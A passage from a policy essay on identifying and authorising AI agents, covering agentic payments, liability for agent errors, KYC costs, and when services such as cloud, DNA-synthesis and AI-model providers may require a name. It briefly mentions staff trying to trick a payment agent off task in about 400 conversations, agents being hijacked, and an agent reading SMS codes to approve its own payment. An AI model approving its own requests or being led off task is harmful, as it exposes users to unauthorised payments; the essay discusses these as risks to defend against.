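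The card companies have focused mostly on recording what the customer wanted. In March, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record that links a customer's identity, her instruction and the agent's action (The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*). Each party sees only the information it needs. In October, EMVCo, which manages the worldwide technical specifications for card payments, was working on a way for everyone involved in a card payment to see what the customer had authorised (PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026)). American Express published its own design the same month but had no live integrations.

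Few people seem ready to let an agent complete a purchase without their approval. Visa's Rubail Birwadker says in PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* that humans will stay involved for now and that true autonomy is still some way off.

A British test shows that an AI agent can collect a payment without receiving the payer's name or bank details. In September the payments company GoCardless and the food bank charity Trussell collected what GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) calls the UK's first live agentic bank payment. A donor chats with an agent, then types her name and bank details into a separate secure form. GoCardless' *What we learned building the UK's first agentic bank payment* (2026) explains that the model receives only her confirmation, so it has no details to leak. Employees tried to trick the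 agent in almost 400 conversations and didn't get it to leave its task. But the agent worked for the charity, and the donor authorised the payment herself, so the test doesn't show how Ruth's bank could tell whether software on the customer's side is really acting for her.

### "Know your agent"

Identity companies such as Entrust and Sumsub sell "know your agent" checks, modelled on "know your customer" checks. Loosemore (2026) uses the term more broadly in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for the consultancy Public Digital. In this broader sense, when an agent presents evidence, the service should check who runs it, what the customer has allowed, and whether the request stays within that permission. The service should also put safeguards on any consequential action, including a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

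The limits on the action matter more because many agents will carry no evidence, including any that work in a browser where Ruth has already logged in to her bank. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a human pressed the button. This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule in his diagram, "No signature, no entry." A bank that applied the rule would reject an unsigned agent that said it was an agent and admit one that posed as Ruth.

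A daily cap works against both. Suppose the bank lets anyone logged in as Ruth send up to $500 a day to payees she hasn't approved before, and asks her to confirm anything above that. A thief who hijacks her agent and goes unnoticed for three days gets at most $1,500, whatever the agent disclosed. The cap has to apply to the daily total, because a $500 limit on each payment would let the thief move $9,000 in 18 payments. Few of Ruth's own payments would exceed the cap, so she wouldn't get so many requests that she stopped reading them.

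EU law already works this way. For most online payments, the customer has to confirm the exact amount and payee. Banks can waive this for payments of up to €30, but they have to ask again once a series of these payments exceeds a set number or total. The paperback could therefore go through without a confirmation, while the builder's $9,000 would normally need one, whether or not the bank knew an AI agent was involved.

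Fresh confirmation fails if the agent can answer it. If the agent runs on Ruth's phone and can read the bank's text messages, it can copy the code and approve its own request. The bank must use a check that the agent can't complete, such as a fingerprint, and show Ruth who will receive the money. Even then, a scammer may trick Ruth into approving a payment. People in the UK lost about £450 million in 2024 to scam payments they had approved themselves.

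Loosemore thinks the early payment schemes show that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together, but he doesn't know whether the same approach will suit benefits, health or housing.

### What financial regulators have said

Regulators have mostly discussed agents as tools for criminals or for banks. FATF's horizon scan, which grew out of a meeting in June 2025, describes scenarios in which agents recruit people to lend out their bank accounts, split money into tiny payments and reroute it when a bank becomes suspicious. Some of its scenarios draw on real cases, but it presents fully automated laundering as a potential risk, and its best-documented cases involve deepfakes. In one, criminals used a video conference with fake executives to persuade a finance chief to transfer $25 million. FATF recommends better detection and stronger identity checks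 on customers. It doesn't propose that agents carry identifiers, which wouldn't have helped the finance chief because he thought he was talking to his colleagues.

In April 2026 the US federal banking agencies updated their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use, but left out generative and agentic AI. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Mike Hsu, who used to head the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main US bank regulators, and his colleagues (2026) argue that this made an existing problem worse, because regulators and banks lack a common vocabulary for agents. They propose a profile for each agent a bank deploys. It would state how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls contain it, and it would lapse after major changes. A profile like this could also be useful for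 customers' agents, but a bank that knew how reliable Ruth's agent was would still need another way to check whether she had sent it.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has chosen supervised trials. GoCardless was the only payment provider among the eight firms in the second round, which began in April. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, is explicitly meant for discussion and doesn't indicate policy.

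### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong?

If Ruth's agent misreads the invoice and sends $9,000 to the wrong builder, she will probably bear the loss under American law. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's alert, describes the law between customers and banks as largely settled, although legislators wrote none of the rules with AI in mind.

| How the agent pays | Main US rule | Who probably bears the loss from an agent's error |
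|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer account | Regulation E | Ruth, because she gave the agent access, unless she had told the bank to stop accepting it |
| Credit card | Regulation Z | The shop, if Ruth refuses the goods or they aren't as agreed; otherwise probably Ruth |
| Wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Ruth, if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith |

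The result would hardly change if courts treated the agent as Ruth's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity, because the transfer would count as her own. She could try to recover the money from the operator, but the law firm sees this as the main unresolved question. Visa requires companies that provide agentic payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. Those rules bind companies in Visa's network. They give Ruth no right to compensation, though they don't stop her from suing.

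These rules give banks little reason to check an agent's authority carefully. If a bank can charge the loss to Ruth, it gains nothing from catching the mistake except keeping her as a customer. It would make more sense for the bank to pay if it ignored a limit it could have checked, and for the operator to pay if its agent broke Ruth's instructions in a way the bank couldn't see. Ruth would pay for mistakes in her own instructions.

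Disputes will therefore depend on what the customer said. In *Who Said 'Buy'?*, Wagner and Mushahwar imagine a consumer who asks for the best deal on running shoes and gets a pair he would never have chosen. A signed mandate might help him less than he expects. If it authorizes "running shoes, up to $150" and the agent paid $140, it proves that the agent stayed within its limits, and so that he should pay. AP2 preserves this evidence but leaves others to decide the dispute.

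American Express says it will in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and has sent the customer's authenticated instruction. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026), customers must first try to return the goods where possible, and claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". The offer addresses a common fear, since 60% of people in one survey worried that an agent would overspend. It also rewards identification, because customers with unregistered agents would have to pay for mistakes that Amex might otherwise cover. That pressure could make registration compulsory in practice.

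### What has KYC achieved?

Before governments extend customer checks to agents, they should consider how well the existing ones work, including whether they keep people from opening accounts. In the World Bank's 2021 survey of financial access, about a quarter of adults without an account gave a lack of documents as one of the reasons. Many of them also lacked money or lived far from a bank, so the checks weren't necessarily what kept them out. But a second document check for their agents would add to the difficulty.

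The records are also valuable to thieves. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff abroad to copy customer data. The stolen data covered nearly 70,000 people and included images of passports and driving licences, which exchanges collect largely because of KYC rules. The thieves used the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money.

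The benefits are much harder to measure. AMLP Forum's *FATF reports progress in strengthening global defences against money laundering* mentions an analysis in which the US Treasury's financial crimes unit linked $12.7 billion in suspected digital-asset scams to 33,904 reports under the Bank Secrecy Act. That is about $375,000 per report, but it doesn't show how much money anyone recovered or how many scams the reports stopped. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU authorities confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. Ronald Pol (2020) concluded that anti-money-laundering policy as a whole affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs businesses more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

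Such figures understate what KYC does because they leave out criminals whom the checks deter and cases in which a bank record identifies a suspect. The figures also cover far more than identity checks. But they give no reason to expect that another layer of identification would sharply reduce crime, especially when criminals can already borrow or fake a customer's identity. Hadfield and colleagues favour stricter checks on agents that do risky things, but they think extending KYC across the economy would be onerous and hard to carry out evenly.

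For Ruth's transfer, a bank could confirm the builder's account number with her instead of spending the same effort on collecting another copy of her passport, which a thief could steal. Confirming the number might stop a thief who had hijacked her agent.

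## When should tool providers and other services be able to require a name?

Banks have to identify their customers, but most of the services an agent uses have no such duty. If a weather service or a cloud company wants to know who the principal is, it needs a reason. Shavit and colleagues accepted high stakes as a reason without defining them. Four questions would make the idea easier to apply:

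- How large is the possible harm, and can anyone undo it?
- Does it fall on outsiders who never agreed to deal with the agent?
- Would knowing the principal prevent the harm or repair it?
- Would a deposit, a usage limit or an anonymous proof do as well?

The answers fit into a simple rule. A service may require a name if

*p* × *L* × *g* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that a transaction causes harm. *L* is the loss, including losses to outsiders, that remains after people have undone what they can. *C* is the harm the demand does through lost privacy, friction and exclusion. The term *g* is the share of the loss that a name would prevent or recover beyond the best alternative. If a name would prevent or recover 70% of the loss and a deposit would do so for 30%, *g* is 40%. Identity escrow is also an alternative, so if a court could open a sealed name, the service may gain little from reading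 it.

Suppose one transaction in 500 causes harm (*p* = 0.2%), *g* is 40% and *C* is $6. If the loss is $5,000, requiring a name saves an average of $4 per transaction, which is too little to justify the $6 cost. If the loss is $50,000, it saves $40, which is enough. The break-even loss is $7,500. For each harmful transaction, the service imposes a total cost of $3,000 on 500 people, and this saves $2,000 in the first case and $20,000 in the second.

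### Numbers nobody has

A payment company can estimate *p* for ordinary fraud from its own records, but nobody can do that for a disaster that has never happened. Estimating *g* is harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the check. A criminal turned away by one service may use another, in which case the first service's figures improve even though its check didn't prevent the crime.

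The least visible part of *C* is the people who never use the service. If someone decides not to ask a medical question because the site requires her name, the site has no record of her.

Rough figures are often enough, though. If misuse of a product could cost $1 trillion, a name would deal with only 10% of that, and asking for one costs $50 at a generous estimate, then the demand is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above one in two billion per order. But this rule could be abused, because one can connect almost any service to a catastrophe, make up a tiny probability and still get a large expected loss. Services should therefore have to show that the risk is concrete, which is the standard that Pattison and colleagues propose for platforms.

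### From weather forecasts to patient records

| Service | Worst plausible misuse | Who bears the loss | Best alternative to a name | Require a name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | Too many requests | The service | A usage limit | No |
| Web search | Too many requests | The service | Prepayment or anonymous tokens | No |
| Bulk email | Scams and spam | Recipients | A deposit and a limit that rises slowly | Only for very large senders |
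| Medical records | Disclosure of someone's illness | The patient | Proof of a right to the record | Usually |
| Large-scale computing | Training a dangerous model | The public | Monitoring of jobs | Yes, above a high threshold |
| DNA synthesis | A dangerous pathogen | The public | Screening of the sequence | Yes |
| AI models with strong cyber or biological abilities | Attacks on computer systems, or help with a weapon | The public | Monitoring and refusals | Yes, for the riskiest uses |

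The US National Weather Service sensibly lets anyone's software fetch forecasts and asks only for a User-Agent string that names the application, ideally with a contact address. An engineer can use that address to contact whoever is causing trouble without knowing their identity.

Search is also easy to misuse, but requiring a name harms the user far more. Searches under Ruth's name would show what she fears about her illness before she has told anyone. The results are public and available from other search engines, so *g* is close to zero for any misuse worse than overloading the service.

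Bulk email harms people who never chose to deal with the sender. Suppose one new account in 200 runs a scam that costs recipients $3,000, an average of $15 per account. Requiring a name might prevent half of that loss. Limiting new accounts to a few hundred messages a day, and raising the limit when few recipients complain, might prevent 40% without a name. That makes *g* 10%, so the name is worth only $1.50 per account. Since 2024 Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove control of a web domain, offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep complaints low. These conditions give senders a reputation to protect without revealing a person's name. For phone scams, Chan and colleagues suggest going further and tagging an agent's internet calls with the identity of whoever controls it. This is easier to defend for a firm that rings 10,000 strangers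 than for Ruth's agent ringing a bookshop.

If Ruth's agent asks a hospital for her test results, rather than for general medical information, the hospital has to know that the results are hers, because disclosure to the wrong person can't be undone. The hospital needs a link between the requester and the record, which is usually a name but doesn't have to be. Sexual health clinics in England let patients use a false name, and a patient number with a secure login would let an agent collect those results. If a researcher's agent requests 10,000 people's records, the hospital should know the identity of both the researcher and the institution, because none of those patients is present to object.

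### Renting 750 chips

Customers who rent computing power at very large scale are nearly always companies, so asking who they are reveals little about anyone's private life. The US government has imposed such checks abroad to keep computing power from Chinese companies and others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

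The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip suppliers are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the matter before going ahead. The licence requirement exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which the bureau considers less dangerous. Data centres that already served the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

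This passes the test better than most identification rules, because it applies only at a scale that few customers reach and concerns a fact about a company. But the threshold counts a single data centre or several that share their work, so a company that rented 400 chips from each of two unconnected centres would apparently stay below it. The rule may also be on weak legal ground. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers.

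The Bureau of Industry and Security's older proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), is harder to justify. It proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, but a company can't tell which customers are foreign until it has asked everyone. Its definition of a cloud service also included proxy services and the systems that look up web addresses, as Slack, Duffy and colleagues explain in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. People use proxies partly to avoid being tracked, and a proxy could do far less damage than 750 chips.

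AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as unfinished in March 2025. A draft House bill dated 11 January (U.S. Congress, 2026) would order the Commerce Department to require similar customer checks to find out whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in American data centres.

A data centre has other controls besides requiring names. Shavit and colleagues suggest that it could shut down a harmful agent itself, perhaps automatically when many new jobs arrive from unknown accounts. It would need a rough idea of what its customers are running, which creates its own privacy problem, but a shutdown could stop harm that a verified company causes by accident.

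### Ordering DNA

A vaccine laboratory and a would-be bioterrorist might order the same piece of a virus. A supplier can't tell them apart from the sequence alone, so it has to know something about the customer, which makes *g* unusually high.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes previously voluntary checks on synthetic DNA sales a condition of federal research funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main requirements. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the desktop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight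 years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks it can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The machines themselves must reject any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. This works just as well if an AI agent is running the laboratory, because the check doesn't depend on who started the job.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several experts' reactions from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also approves, but warns that someone could buy many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only newly made machines, not the many that laboratories already have, and that there are other ways to alter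 DNA.

Privately funded buyers are the largest gap in screening, because they can use suppliers that don't check anyone. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also aims to keep criminals from finding out which suppliers don't, which may matter more than the percentage. If 80% of suppliers screen, an attacker who picks one at random has a 20% chance of avoiding screening, but an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can always avoid it, and *g* falls to zero.

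Congress could close much of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and researchers and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in June. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the same title as the bill, the legislation would require suppliers to verify customers' identity and undergo audits, with penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. Suppliers would also have to support a way to detect orders split among several of them while preserving customers' privacy. Such detection would address part of Esvelt's objection, and it is a better use of cryptography than a shared list of everyone who buys DNA.

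Foreign suppliers could remain a problem, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that they may adopt American screening rules to keep access to American customers. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

### AI models that can hack

AI companies have mostly set their own customer checks for models with strong cyber or biological abilities. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations that wanted to use certain advanced models through its API to have someone verify their identity with a government-issued ID. Each ID can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 the company added Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individuals who verify their identity use its models for security work with fewer interruptions. Companies can apply for access for whole teams, and researchers who need still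 more permissive models can seek an invitation. In biology, OpenAI has offered less restricted models to institutions after reviewing their purpose and safety controls.

The reasoning is the same as for DNA. A request to find a flaw in a piece of software could come from its owner or from a thief, but a passport doesn't show a person's skill or intentions. Many security researchers work under pseudonyms, and a long record of responsibly reporting flaws under a pseudonym is better evidence of good faith than a legal name. A platform that pays researchers for such reports could confirm the record to the AI company without sharing the researcher's name.

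Because the company also runs the model, it can watch for misuse and stop it, so requiring a name adds less. Verification still helps the company keep out people it has banned and trace attacks its monitoring missed. Most of this benefit disappears if anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

With agents, the company's direct customer is often an operator with many users. If the operator passes the check once and then gives all its users the same access, the company knows the operator's name but not the name of the person using the model to hack. The operator should have to verify the users who want the restricted abilities, and no others.

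### Limits on the demand

Even a service that passes the test can ask too early, keep too much or use the data for something else.

A service should ask for a name when a customer tries to do something risky, rather than at sign-up. If only 50 of a cloud company's 10,000 customers rent enough chips to matter, asking at sign-up creates 9,950 unnecessary identity records. The American DNA framework of 2024, which the November policy replaced, made a similar exception. According to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins, suppliers didn't have to verify a customer's legitimacy for certain sequences on the list of concern that posed no known risk. For desktop DNA machines, by contrast, the Center describes a check on both the buyer and the buyer's institution, because whoever has the machine can make many sequences later.

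If a service asks for a name partway through a job, the agent may have to stop and wait for Ruth to wake up. Shavit and colleagues give a similar example of an unfinished job, in which someone switches off an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations. Services should therefore publish their thresholds in a form that software can read, so an agent can warn its principal before it starts. They also need to add up each customer's activity, for which a pairwise pseudonym is enough, because people will otherwise split a large job into small ones.

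Once a customer's identity has been checked, the service should keep as little data as it can. A cloud company rarely needs to keep a picture of a passport, for example. It can instead store the result of the check, the date and a code that the verifier can trace.

Records also need a deletion date, because the risk of a leak grows the longer they are kept. If a service has a 2% chance of a breach each year, records it keeps for eight years have about a 15% chance of leaking. The right period depends on how long it takes to discover harm. Eight years may be reasonable for DNA orders, since investigators might have to trace a pathogen long after the sale. Recipients notice spam within days, so an email service could delete most identity records a few months after an account closes.

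A service that requires a name must not use it for any purpose other than the one it was collected for. Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target advertisements. More than 140 million users supplied these details during that time, and in 2022 the company agreed to pay $150 million to settle the US government's case. A ban on other uses should cover advertising, price setting, training AI models and sale to data brokers, though courts could still order disclosure.

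People need a way to appeal when a service refuses them or rejects their documents. The service should give a reason and have a person review the case within a few days. But a detailed explanation would help attackers pass next time, so a DNA supplier can reasonably tell a customer that it has refused an order without revealing which part of the sequence caused the refusal, as long as an outside reviewer can see the full reason. The appeal also shouldn't require more personal data than the original demand, or people with the most to lose will give up.

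### Who sets the threshold?

A service that applies the formula to its own customers has reasons to get it wrong. Suppose a weather company can earn $2 from the data of each user who gives a name. Requiring names drives some people away, which costs the company an average of 50 cents per user. The company still gains $1.50 per user, although the name prevents no harm and costs each user $6. A service might also require names to keep out a rival's agents, as Amazon's critics suspect in the Perplexity case.

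A DNA supplier with only private customers has the opposite incentive, to ask for too few names. Checking each order is expensive and loses it sales, while the victims of a misused order would be strangers. NTI reports that the White House recognises this problem in its policy, since responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. Without outside rules, services will tend to demand names too often when the data is profitable, and not often enough when the danger falls on outsiders.

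The law should therefore set a minimum for the few services that could cause a catastrophe and a maximum for everyone else. Legislators could make the maximum easier to enforce by removing the profit from collecting names. If the weather company may not sell names or use them for advertising, it loses 50 cents by asking and will probably stop. Nobody has to estimate *p* or *g* for this to work. An independent verifier that confirms a customer's identity without handing over the data would have much the same effect, provided its fee doesn't depend on how many people it checks.

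Regulators aren't neutral either. A government may want the records for its own purposes, and large companies may welcome expensive checks that small competitors can't afford. Hopkins lists the capture of regulators by industry as a risk of DNA screening. Regulators may also lack money. NIST has to write the standards for the DNA policy and test the screeners, but only if funding is available, and Endy doubts that it is assured.

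Thresholds also become outdated as chips improve. Fewer chips will be needed to provide 12 million units of processing performance, and customers who use that much may no longer be unusual. The White House policy calls for a review at least every four years, while NTI wants Congress to require one every two. Even two years is a long time in AI, so a threshold should lapse unless the regulator renews it with new evidence.

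Regulators will not inspect the sign-up form of every weather service, so the default for ordinary tools has to be simple enough to work without inspections. Under this default, a service may require a name only if it has published its reason, and a user who thinks the reason is false can complain to the data protection authority.
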